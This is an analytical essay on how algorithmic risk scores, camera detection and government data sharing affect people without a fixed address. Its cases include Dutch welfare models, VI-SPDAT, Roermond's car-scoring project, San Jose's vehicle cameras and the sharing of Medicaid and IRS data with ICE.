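Address data can also stand in for ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a risk score to decide which grants to check. The score used only three factors and was higher for younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents. Distance was relevant because students who lived with their parents were not entitled to the higher grant for living away. But the score put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk group more often. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

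Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, checked whether an auditor could have found this without data on anyone's background. Their software groups similar records and searches for a group that the score flags unusually often. The group it found had many vocational students living near their parents, which matched what the auditors already knew from national statistics.

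The same method might show that a score flags frequent movers, even if no field identifies them as a group. This would require records that include their moves and enough frequent movers to form a cluster.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. In 2019 it began designing a model called Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and gave journalists several versions of the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains that the model used only 15 characteristics and was trained on 3,400 past investigations.

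The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, because a postcode can reveal ethnicity, but kept the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says the model also used information on each applicant's home address and housing situation. The city apparently did not worry that a history of many addresses might itself put people at a disadvantage.

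The city measured fairness mainly by comparing how many people the model wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in each group. Other reasonable measures gave conflicting results. In figures published in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications needed no investigation, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But of the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch turned out not to need investigating, which looks unfair to the Dutch. When the share of applications that need investigating differs between groups, a city generally can't equalise all these measures at once.

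The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities about equally often. This widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Correcting for one group can therefore hurt another, and the city would not notice the harm unless it also measured the second group.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the reverse of the original bias. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at picking out the applications that needed checking. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city's own analysis showed that caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals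 more often, so stopping the software did not remove the bias.

Lighthouse received results broken down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not by housing. The pilot probably included too few people without an address to measure how often the model wrongly flagged them. If they made up 1% of the pilot, there were 16. If the model had wrongly flagged four of them, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 52%. To measure such a rate to within ten percentage points, the city would need about 72 people without an address, which at 1% would require a pilot of about 7,200 applications.

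### Britain's fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The department's analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out which groups did worse because it said fraudsters could use the details. It had not yet analysed race, sex or religion.

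The published findings do not cover people without an address either. This omission may matter more here than in the Dutch cities, because someone who has just lost a home has good reason to ask for an advance. The department's main defence is that staff always make the final decision. That should prevent some wrongful refusals, but someone the model flags may still wait longer for the money while staff check the claim.

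No published test of these systems shows how often they wrongly flagged people without a fixed address. The models might harm these people or hardly affect them.

### Scores for people who have no home

In many American cities, homeless people need a high score to get housing. The best-known scoring tool is the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, which the consulting firm OrgCode and partners created in 2013. An interviewer asks about health, risks and housing history and adds up a score out of 17. At least 40 states adopted versions of it, according to Coda Story, an online magazine. Everyone who takes the survey is homeless or close to it, so lacking an address doesn't set anyone apart, and a long time without one can add points.

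San Francisco built its own version and kept the weights secret so that caseworkers could not coach their clients. A breakdown obtained by a campaign group showed that more than 15 years of homelessness added 15 points and needing help with daily activities added nine. An 87-year-old woman who had been homeless for 40 years still did not qualify for housing.

An unanswered question in San Francisco's survey can count against people by making them look less in need, whereas a blank in a fraud model may make them look suspicious. The survey questions cover drug use, sexual assault and suicide hotlines, so people have good reasons to skip them. Xander, a young applicant who had just left an abusive family, walked out of the first assessment without a score and went back to the family.

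Research on VI-SPDAT gives good reason to doubt its scores. In 2018 the psychologist Molly Brown and colleagues found problems with the scores' consistency, and found that they did not predict who would return to homeless services. In 2019 the consultancy C4 Innovations found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people in four communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. The news site The Markup found a similar gap in Los Angeles in 2023.

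Two groups could score differently because their needs differ, so a gap in scores doesn't prove that the scores are less accurate for one group. But many points depend on telling a stranger about trauma or having been treated for an illness. People who distrust officials or have had less medical care will tend to score too low, and in the United States both are more common among Black people.

OrgCode announced in late 2020 that it would phase out the tool. Its designer, Iain De Jong, said cities had misused it by using only the score to decide who got housing, when it was meant to help caseworkers plan support.

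Some places have moved to scores based on official records. In 2020, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania replaced VI-SPDAT with a model that uses county data to predict events such as jail bookings, stays in psychiatric hospitals and frequent emergency-room visits. People no longer have to describe their worst experiences to an interviewer. But someone who arrived last month, or who avoids hospitals, may have almost no records and look as if they need little help. The county has an alternative assessment for people with too little history, which is much better than treating missing records as a sign of low need, but staff have to notice who needs it.

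There is little research on whether the newer models are fair. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reviewed 57 papers and found that only nine examined fairness or bias. It also describes a study in which caseworkers and homeless people doubted that official records and the outcomes the model predicted measured need well.

San Francisco's housing department acknowledges that some caseworkers coach their clients, and says they do it because they care. One interviewer told Coda Story that he replaced phrases such as "substance abuse" with gentler ones. Staff cannot change a score, but a client can ask for a review, which is slow and requires more personal information, or retake the survey after six months. Soonavala and Tracey (2025), in *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*, draw on research with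 frontline workers to argue that people should oversee these systems. Oversight could help someone like the 87-year-old woman, but informal coaching favours people with an experienced caseworker over those without one.

### When a score helps and when it harms

Suppose 1,000 people have the 26.9% score from the worked example. About 269 have an error in their claim and 731 do not. If the office phones them all to check that their address is up to date, most of the 731 lose a few minutes, and some of the 269 avoid a debt. If the office instead stops all their payments until they prove where they live, the 731 lose money they are entitled to, and those without an address may never get it back. The score is equally accurate in both cases. Police risk scores can do similar harm when officers treat a high score as grounds for suspicion.

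El Aazani and colleagues similarly judge profiling less risky when its purpose is to help claimants correct mistakes. They would also keep some random checks, so that a city doesn't train its next model only on people like those it already suspected. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, suggested that cities look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. But a search that relied on the population register would miss people who are not in it, just as Estonia's family benefit offers do.

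Scores meant to help people can have the same fault. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) proposes using public records to find buildings where tenants are likely to face eviction, and sending caseworkers there. This could prevent people from losing their homes. But caseworkers would find more cases in the buildings they visited, which could lead to even more caseworkers being sent there. The plan also wouldn't help people who don't live in a building.

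When housing is scarce, a score meant to help people also harms those it ranks too low. In San Francisco, 69% of the single adults assessed between July 2018 and June 2021 fell below the threshold for housing. A more accurate score might change who gets a flat, but it would not increase the number of flats.

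## Does automated detection lead to help or to enforcement?

People without a fixed address can come to officials' attention without applying for anything. A camera can pick out the van they drive or the car they sleep in, and software can send the vehicle's location to an outreach worker, a police patrol or a tow-truck driver. The outcome often depends more on who gets the alert and what they are legally allowed to do than on how well the software works.

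### Points for cars in Roermond

In 2019 Dutch police began scoring cars on their way into Roermond, a small city near the German border, in an experiment called the Sensing project. The city's designer outlet centre attracts millions of shoppers a year, along with pickpockets and shoplifters. *Data correlation helps recognize pickpockets*, the launch announcement from the police's research partner, Eindhoven University of Technology, described a plan to combine number plates, camera images, marketing data and social media messages so that police could stop gangs before they stole anything.

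The system that police actually ran was simpler. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020), the main investigation of the project, describes cameras that read number plates and recognise a car's make, model and colour. Software compared each car with a profile and gave it points for each feature that matched. If the total was high enough, officers on patrol got an alert, which police called a "hit". Police kept the points for each feature secret, but Amnesty used interviews and news reports to work out what they had probably included:

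- several people in the car
- a route from Germany towards the outlet centre
- a Romanian or German number plate
- a small white German rental car, three to five years old
- a car that was stolen, had false plates or had a link to earlier crime

A stolen car is a good reason to stop someone, but the other features in the profile fit many ordinary shoppers. Police themselves doubted the first feature, since most visitors come with other people. The justice minister later told parliament that German rental cars had not helped distinguish thieves from other people, and that police had dropped them from the profile (Buitenweg and Grapperhaus (2020), in *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*).

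Officials gave several accounts of the number plates. In 2018 police said that a Romanian plate added points to a car's score. In 2019 they said that Eastern European thieves rarely drove cars with Eastern European plates. In August 2020 they told Amnesty International that the plate rule was switched off because it was too general. Four months later the minister told parliament that the profile included the plate's country (Van Beukering-Huijbregts, Verhoeven and Grapperhaus (2020), in *Vragen van de leden Van Beukering-Huijbregts en Verhoeven (beiden D66)*). If police were right in 2019, the rule would have helped catch few thieves and still sent officers after innocent Romanian drivers.

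### Who counts as a "mobile bandit"

Police designed the project to catch "mobile bandits". The Dutch government used a 2010 European Union definition in its written reply to Amnesty, *Mobiel banditisme in Roermond*. The definition covers groups that live off theft or fraud over a wide area and operate internationally, and it does not mention nationality.

The local police study behind the profile was narrower. According to Amnesty International, it excluded anyone who had Dutch nationality, was born in the Netherlands or was registered as living there. Someone registered at a Dutch address therefore could not count as a mobile bandit in the study, even if they travelled a long way to steal. National guidelines for prosecutors also give decisive weight to having no permanent residence in the country, so if two people committed the same theft, prosecutors would prioritise the one without a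 Dutch address.

Between 2010 and 2014, police recorded 1,854 people suspected of shoplifting or pickpocketing in Roermond. Of these, 1,106 were Dutch and 313 (17%) met the definition of mobile banditry. The government says mobile groups commit about a third of these crimes. Both figures could be right if members of these groups steal more often than other suspects, but the minister refused to publish the analysis.

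The study also linked mobile banditry to Roma, although Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity. It relied partly on Bulgarian and Romanian police, who estimated that Roma committed 90% of pickpocketing in their countries. The minister replied that ethnicity was not in the profile. This may be literally true, but a number plate can stand in for ethnicity, and the study shows whom police had in mind. Police in southern Sweden used the word "itinerant" in much the same way for their file on Roma.

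### Twenty stops

In the last three months of 2019, the system produced 199 hits, which led to 20 checks. Officers often got the alert too late and could not find the car. Buitenweg and Grapperhaus record the minister's statement that the system had correctly selected about half of the cars officers checked. *Reactie Amnesty International op kabinetsreactie rapport ‘We Sense Trouble’* (Oudshoorn, 2021), a rebuttal from the director of Amnesty's Dutch branch, points out that this means ten cars, and that nobody has said how many of the checks led to criminal proceedings.

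The count was ten out of 20, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Officers also looked at each car before deciding whether to stop it, so the result may partly reflect their judgment rather than the software. The minister said that police needed more checks before they could judge the system.

The government also defended the project by saying that only one journey in a thousand produced a hit, but thieves are also rare. At the late 2019 rate, police would have got about 800 hits a year, compared with an average of 63 suspects a year who met the definition in the earlier study. These figures don't prove that most hits were wrong, because police do not catch every thief and one gang may visit many times, but they suggest that a low hit rate is not evidence of accuracy.

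Police also defined success broadly. If a car left Roermond after officers had stopped it or only driven past it, they assumed they had prevented a crime. They would have assumed this even if the car held a family going home after a wrong turn.

### What happened to a false hit

When officers responded to a hit, the control room entered the car in a police database in connection with mobile banditry. Amnesty International argues that this created a feedback loop. An earlier link to mobile banditry added points to the score, so an innocent driver whom police had stopped once would score higher on the next visit.

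The minister denied this. He said that if a check found nothing suspicious, the car went on a "whitelist" and would not produce another hit. This would prevent repeat hits on that car if the officer recorded the result properly, but not on a different car that the same family later bought or rented. The whitelist is itself a police record, and police also kept every hit for a year and the movements of all other cars for a month.

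The government rejected Amnesty's main conclusions. It argued that the project was not mass surveillance because police were looking for a particular kind of offender. The minister said the project helped officers to notice things and was not predictive policing. He also stressed that an officer always decided whether to stop a car. This protects against careless use of the score, but much less against prejudice, because an officer who shares the assumptions behind the profile will probably agree with the score.

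Dutch courts had already considered a cruder method from an earlier project called Moelander, in which police selected cars for checks because they had Central or Eastern European plates. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that this treated people unequally and needed a strong justification. In June 2020 an appeal court found no such justification in the case before it. The government takes the 2018 ruling to mean only that nationality cannot be the sole reason for a stop, which would allow a profile to use plates alongside other features.

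In October 2020 members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to ensure that police algorithms did not use ethnicity or nationality, or signs of them, as a risk factor (Van Beukering-Huijbregts (2020), in *Motie van het lid Van Beukering-Huijbregts c.s*). By December the Sensing project was at a standstill. Police had other priorities during the pandemic, and thefts had fallen sharply. The minister refused to formally end the project but said its steering group was considering whether to keep it running. It is unclear from the public record whether it restarted.

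Dutch police have since stopped using a different system, which predicted where crimes were likely to happen. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, Van Weel (2026) explained that its practical value was unclear and fixing its faults would cost more than it was worth. The minister also said that the EU's AI Act now bans systems that rely solely on profiling to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A new version of the Roermond system might escape the ban because it would score cars and leave the decision to an officer. It would probably still have to meet the Act's strict rules for high-risk systems.

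### San Jose's search for people living in vehicles

In December 2023, San Jose, California, began sending a Toyota with about six cameras around its southern districts. GovTech's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps* describes how four companies ran the footage through their software to identify parked vehicles that people were living in. The city also considered using the software to find tents. One company's software looked for litter on the road, lines of parked recreational vehicles (RVs) and unexpected objects, such as a coffee maker on a dashboard.

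The city gets thousands of calls a year about vehicles that seem abandoned. Its chief information officer said the project would show where to send outreach teams. Officials told the companies to ignore faces and number plates, and promised not to share anything with the police during the trial. The mayor, Matt Mahan, described the purpose a little differently, saying the city needed to know where all the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them".

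The software identified lived-in RVs with about 70% accuracy, but lived-in cars with only 10 to 15%. It is unclear whether these figures are the share of lived-in vehicles that the software found or the share of its alerts that were right. If they are the share of alerts, most of the cars it flagged were not lived in.

During the trial, the city council agreed to develop bans on RVs near schools, limits on parking large vehicles and new tow-away zones. The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 RVs. In January 2025 it started a programme called Oversized and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement, which clears streets by turning them into temporary tow-away zones. Later that year the council allowed police to arrest people for trespassing if they repeatedly refused shelter.

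San Jose has kept the cameras. McMurray (2025), in *AI-powered cameras mounted on cars and street sweepers are spotting road hazards*, reports that the system identified potholes correctly 97% of the time on street sweepers. The article describes a search for potholes and debris, not for lived-in vehicles, and there is no public sign that the city made its search for lived-in vehicles permanent. But the article also reports that the city was adding cameras to parking-enforcement vehicles. Other cities have used similar equipment for enforcement from the start. CBS News' *Rancho Cordova deploys AI cameras to find code violations across the city* reports that officers in Rancho Cordova, near Sacramento, drive around with AI cameras looking for breaches of city rules.

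### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a city has 100,000 parked cars and people live in 500 of them. Its software detects 70% of the lived-in cars and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Lived in | Not lived in | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 350 | 1,990 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 97,510 | 97,660 |

Only 350 of the 2,340 flags, or 15%, are right. If b is the share of cars that people live in, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

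bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The result is low because b is so small. If the same software scanned 1,000 parked RVs and people lived in half of them, it would flag 350 correctly and ten wrongly, so 97% of its flags would be right. This may partly explain why San Jose's software did so much better with RVs than with cars.

The software could be useful to an outreach team even if only 15% of the cars it flags have someone in them. The team would find someone in about one out of seven flagged cars, compared with one out of 200 cars checked at random. If each check took ten minutes, the team would need 390 hours to find the 350 cars, or a little over an hour for each.

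The city could also drive past on a second night and keep only the cars that the software flagged twice. If the software's mistakes were unrelated from one night to the next, this would leave 245 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, making 86% correct. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a car with camping gear on the back seat will probably look lived-in on both nights. The city would miss more than half of the people it was looking for, and it would have a record of where the others slept.

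Much of the harm from benefits investigations comes from investigating the wrong people, but towing does the most harm when the software correctly flags a car that someone lives in, because the tow takes away their home. Most of the 1,990 owners whose cars the software wrongly flagged have a home to go to, and can move the car or explain that nobody lives in it. More accurate software would therefore make an outreach programme more helpful, but would make a towing programme more damaging to the people it finds.

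### Laws that turn a sighting into an offence

In Britain, a landowner can usually see a roadside camp without any software. In 2022, Parliament made the consequences for people living in these camps much harsher. Under the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act, an adult in England or Wales who lives in a vehicle on land without permission commits an offence if they refuse to leave when the landowner or police ask and their stay has caused, or is likely to cause, significant damage, disruption or distress. The penalty is up to three months in prison or a fine of up to £2,500, and police can seize the vehicle, which may be the family's home.

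Ministers argued that some camps leave behind waste and damage that landowners have to pay for, and that existing powers were too slow. But Friends, Families and Travellers collected police responses to the government's consultation and found that most opposed a new criminal offence, and many thought the real problem was a shortage of sites.

The Act also extended the ban on returning after police or a landowner tell people to leave, from three months to 12. A family ordered to leave each place after two weeks could previously have avoided breaking a ban by rotating among eight places, but would now need 27.

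Wendy Smith, a Romany Gypsy, challenged the Act in the High Court. In May 2024 the court ruled that the longer bans discriminated against Gypsies and Travellers without justification, since they have so few lawful places to stop. The judge rejected the rest of the challenge, so the offence and the power to seize vehicles remained in force. The court could only declare the bans incompatible with human rights law, so they would stay in force until Parliament changed them. The government later accepted that the bans had to change.

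Automated detection could make such bans easier to enforce. To prosecute someone for coming back after ten months, officials have to recognise the person or the vehicle, and a number-plate camera identifies a returning vehicle more reliably than a farmer does from memory. There is no good public evidence that British police routinely use cameras this way.

The US Supreme Court gave cities more freedom to punish people for camping in public in June 2024. It held in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* that fining or jailing them is not cruel and unusual punishment, even if they have nowhere else to go. Grants Pass, Oregon, defined campsites to include vehicles with bedding in them. More than 100 American cities have since passed new camping bans or tightened old ones.

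Other legal limits still apply. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Los Angeles ban on using a vehicle as "living quarters" because it was too vague. Officers had relied on signs such as food, clothes and bedding in a car, which many people carry on a long trip. Software that looks for a coffee maker on a dashboard relies on similar evidence. In 2021 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that Seattle had imposed an excessive fine when it charged a man about $550 to recover the impounded truck he lived in.

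### Old suspicions in Indian police databases

Indian police have files on many members of denotified tribes, and some researchers fear that software is spreading the suspicions recorded in them. The Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS) connects nearly all of India's police stations. An officer who once had to ask another station for a paper file can now search for a person's record electronically.

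In *Settled Habits, New Tricks*, Bokil, Khare and colleagues (2021) argue that this revives the colonial idea of hereditary criminals. Police keep "history sheets" on people they consider likely to offend, and the habitual offender laws that replaced the Criminal Tribes Act encouraged them to keep watching the same communities. A family could once get away from a hostile police station by moving on, but if one station opens a file on a man mainly because of his community, a shared database can now make that file available to police in every district he travels through.

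A database of this kind can be accurate in a narrow sense and still do harm. Software might correctly match a man at a bus station to his police file, which would count as a success in testing, even though the file contains only an officer's suspicion from years ago.

For *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, Marda and Narayan (2020) spent time with the Delhi police to study a system that maps where crime is likely. They found that biases in how police collect data, including records of emergency calls, would carry over into the maps. Missing addresses could make this worse. If operators record every call from a large informal settlement at the same landmark, the map will show one dangerous spot instead of many scattered incidents, which any neighbourhood of that size might have.

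Neither study measured how often software led police to stop or arrest denotified people, and the size of the effect is unknown. Their arguments rest on the history of the records and on how police use them. In May 2024, India's Supreme Court noted studies alleging that police kept history sheets selectively on denotified communities because of caste bias, and urged state governments to protect these communities from such treatment.

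The police also have a case for sharing records. Some thieves move between districts, and an officer who can't see records from elsewhere may release someone wanted by another station. A record of convictions and open warrants would serve this purpose without the history sheets.

### Has detection brought anyone help?

Cities have good reasons to look for people who live outdoors or in vehicles. Those that rely on complaints tend to send staff where neighbours object most, and may never reach someone parked behind a warehouse. A car with cameras can cover every street. Some places are also dangerous to sleep in. The Governor of California's *California to help San Jose lower its unsheltered homelessness* (2025) gives priority to camps close to moving traffic, in confined spaces or in unstable structures. A warning before a flood or fire could also save lives.

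Rubin (2026), in *San Jose reports 32% drop in homeless population with new tracking model*, writes that the number of unsheltered people in San Jose fell by nearly a third in 18 months. Officials credited more temporary housing and a new system for tracking homelessness. The drop is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the cameras helped. Some people may also have left because of the tow-away zones, and figures from the new tracking system may not be comparable with older counts.

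No public evaluation shows how many people the camera trial found, or how many of them later got a bed or lost a vehicle. The city published the software's accuracy, but these counts can't be worked out from that.

Enforcement is also easier to expand than help. In October 2025, San Jose agreed to clear camps from state land within the city. The Governor of California reports that the state had removed 115 camps there in the previous financial year, over 50% more than the year before. He also reports that San Jose had told the state it could not provide the services needed for a joint task force on camps.

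The satellite-guided vaccination survey of herders in Ethiopia is the clearest case of detection used for people's benefit. The images only helped to measure the problem, and a health worker still had to bring the vaccines. But the researchers had no power to evict anyone, so being found posed little risk to a family.

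## Can data collected for one purpose be kept from others?

A government that wanted to move herders in Ethiopia could ask for the map of their camps that researchers made for the vaccination survey. Any list of people without a fixed address could be misused in a similar way. A family can register at a clinic fairly safely if its records stay there, and in that case campaigners for better data are mostly right. But if police or immigration officers can get the records later, every enrolment is also a risk, and people who want to stay out of official records have a much stronger case.

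A family can't easily judge this risk when it registers, because it depends on what some future government will want to know.

### How the barriers work and fail

| Barrier | What it should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Stop an agency from reusing data for an unrelated purpose | Exceptions for crime or immigration, or a new law |
| Census secrecy | Restrict answers to statistical use | A legislature suspends it, or tables show where a group lives |
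| Separate databases | Stop one office from seeing another's files | Software joins them by identity number, or by name and birth date |
| Deletion | Leave nothing to pass on | Someone has kept a copy |

The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to state why they collect personal data and bars them from reusing it for an incompatible purpose. But governments can make exceptions, and Britain's version has one for immigration control. In the United States, a federal agency can publish a notice declaring a new "routine use" for its records if it is compatible with the original purpose.

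Census answers usually have stronger protection, but the US Congress suspended it in 1942 because of the war. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau had already given the army tables that showed, without naming anyone, which city blocks Japanese Americans lived on.

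Not collecting the data is a more reliable protection. Privacy International's *Voter Disenfranchisement* argues that voter registers should not contain irrelevant details such as religion, because officials can use them to exclude people. But campaigners for denotified tribes and Travellers want governments to record more about these groups. An ethnic category that helps a council plan services would also make it easier for someone to list the group's members.

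### Why governments join records

An office can't tell that someone is claiming the same benefit in two districts unless the districts' lists are compared. Governments also join records so that people have to give each fact only once. Joining records can help people without a fixed address the most, because they may be able to keep a benefit without receiving a form or explaining their situation to each office.

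A complete ban on sharing would therefore hurt many of the people it was meant to protect. But these uses need very little data. To check for a double claim, one office can ask another whether a particular person is already claiming and get a yes or no. It doesn't need a copy of the other office's file, with everyone's address in it.

### Medicaid records

In July 2025, the agency that runs Medicaid (CMS) agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, according to a timeline by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. A group of states had already sued. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the sharing of those states' data in August.

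In December he allowed part of it, because he found that sharing basic information was "clearly authorized by law", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* lists the six permitted fields:

- citizenship
- immigration status
- address
- phone number
- date of birth
- Medicaid ID

For the states that sued, the order covered only immigrants without lawful status, and CMS could not share their medical details. These immigrants generally can't enrol in full Medicaid, but the programme pays hospitals for treating them in emergencies, so a man could be in these records because an ambulance had taken him to hospital.

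Finding people was clearly a large part of the purpose of sharing the Medicaid data. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes ELITE, an app run by the data company Palantir that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) broke the order's limits on data sharing the day after they took effect. On 7 January 2026, it sent Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. In late May, Judge Chhabria paused the sharing for immigration enforcement, and ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received.

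In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the file on millions of people again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it had deleted this copy without using it for enforcement, but a day later it found that half a dozen users still had the January version. ICE had also passed that version to Palantir, which said it had purged the data (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure the agency had found every variation of the file.

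These look more like careless mistakes than a plan to evade the court, but carelessness is enough to defeat a rule that depends on deleting data. The legal position is still unsettled. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that in September Chhabria told 22 states and the government to agree on how far his order reaches, because he was unsure how it applied to people brought to the country as children who have temporary protection from deportation. The government wants access to data on more groups of immigrants.

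### Tax and food-aid records

ICE's request for tax records shows even more clearly that it wanted addresses. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave ICE the last known addresses of about 47,300 taxpayers in response to one bulk request, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*.

The law the IRS relied on requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, even when the agency is asking for an address. This makes random searches harder, because the agency has to know something about each person first. The IRS's procedure required only a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains, so a postcode alone would have passed.

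Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the IRS's sharing of taxpayer addresses with ICE in November 2025. She later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, in roughly 90% of the disclosures, by not confirming that ICE had supplied an address. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026) adds that some of the addresses ICE did supply were clearly deficient.

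In a separate case, appeal judges were more favourable to the government, concluding that addresses "do not receive any special protection from disclosure", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. But that case did not deal with how the IRS had actually shared the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. In September 2026 another panel of the same court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's block, FedScoop reports, so the IRS still cannot share the data this way. A second order, from Massachusetts, bars ICE from using taxpayer addresses. The government has appealed against that order, according to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*.

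A last known address can be a poor guide to where someone without a fixed address sleeps. If a man gives his sister's house as a care-of address, agents who look for him there may find only her. People who let a relative use their address take on some of the risk.

The Agriculture Department demanded the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who receive food stamps. It said it wanted to find fraud and duplicate claims, but some states feared that it would pass the data to immigration officers. Many states complied, but others sued. A federal judge in California blocked the demand in the states that sued in October 2025.

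Other rulings have been mixed. In September 2026 a New York judge refused to block a health department plan to share aid recipients' information with agencies including Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* says the charities that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. The next month another judge declared it illegal to send state voter data to Homeland Security, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

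### Records about homeless people

The White House's executive order *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (24 July 2025) directs the housing secretary to "allow or require" organisations that receive federal homelessness money to collect health-related information from everyone they help. The secretary must also require them to share it with law enforcement "in circumstances permitted by law". Under the same clause, the organisations should use the data to get people medical care, which can be hard to arrange without it.

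The order doesn't repeal any privacy law, but it could require shelters to share data that the law now only allows them to share. Federal health privacy rules, for example, let a clinic give police limited details to help them locate a suspect, but the clinic can refuse. If its grant required it to share whatever the law permits, it could lose the grant by refusing.

The order also tells departments to consider giving priority for some grants to places that, among other conditions, adequately map and check where homeless sex offenders are. Police have a stronger reason to locate people already required by law to register than to see everyone's health records. All these provisions depend on departments to carry them out, and it is unclear from the public record how far the housing department has imposed the data-sharing requirement.

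ICE has already used the courts to get records from a shelter. In August 2025 it began demanding the names and birth dates of all the men in New York's last emergency shelter for migrants, a converted warehouse in the Bronx. ICE knew the address but needed to find out who slept there.

On 6 November 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan enforced a narrower version of the demand. He found that the city had not shown that producing the list would be "unduly burdensome" (Higgins, 2026, *Federal judge rules Mamdani administration must give ICE names of Bronx shelter*). The city must give the names and related records to a special master, a person the court appoints to handle them (De Avila, 2026, *Court Orders NYC to Give Names of Shelter Residents to ICE*). ICE should then receive only the details of residents with "serious criminal histories".

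This covers people charged with any of eight crimes, including murder, robbery and burglary (Sundaram, 2026, *ICE subpoena puts a spotlight on the last emergency migrant shelter*). ICE said it knew of 12 such residents. The shelter housed just over 1,400 men in June, so ICE may have no right to see data on more than 99% of them. The special master is a safeguard for those men, and a government has a legitimate interest in finding someone charged with murder. But a charge is not a conviction, and the city's sanctuary laws, which limit cooperation with ICE, did not stop the court from enforcing the demand. On 10 November the city was still deciding whether to appeal.

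In a similar case in Britain, *The Observer* reported in 2017 that the Home Office had obtained a map, made by London's city government, showing where rough sleepers of different nationalities were. At the time, immigration officers were removing European Union citizens for sleeping rough. Such a map could show officers which streets to visit even if it named no one. The High Court ruled the removal policy unlawful in December 2017.

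### When one register decides everything

Sharing can also spread mistakes. On 30 October 2026, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the Indian minister for village government, said that officials would identify people who receive benefits by their biometrics and voter card number, and no longer on the basis of Aadhaar. *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now* (Choubey, 2026) connects the change to a new village government scheme. The Election Commission was still revising the voter rolls, and the revision had already left many people off.

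Singh cited fraud as his reason. IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that local centres can make an Aadhaar card for anyone "within five minutes". The worry has some basis. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026), which opposes the plan, notes that in 2015 Delhi had Aadhaar numbers equal to 128% of its adult population. The issuing agency blamed migration and old census figures, but it has also been slow to cancel dead people's numbers.

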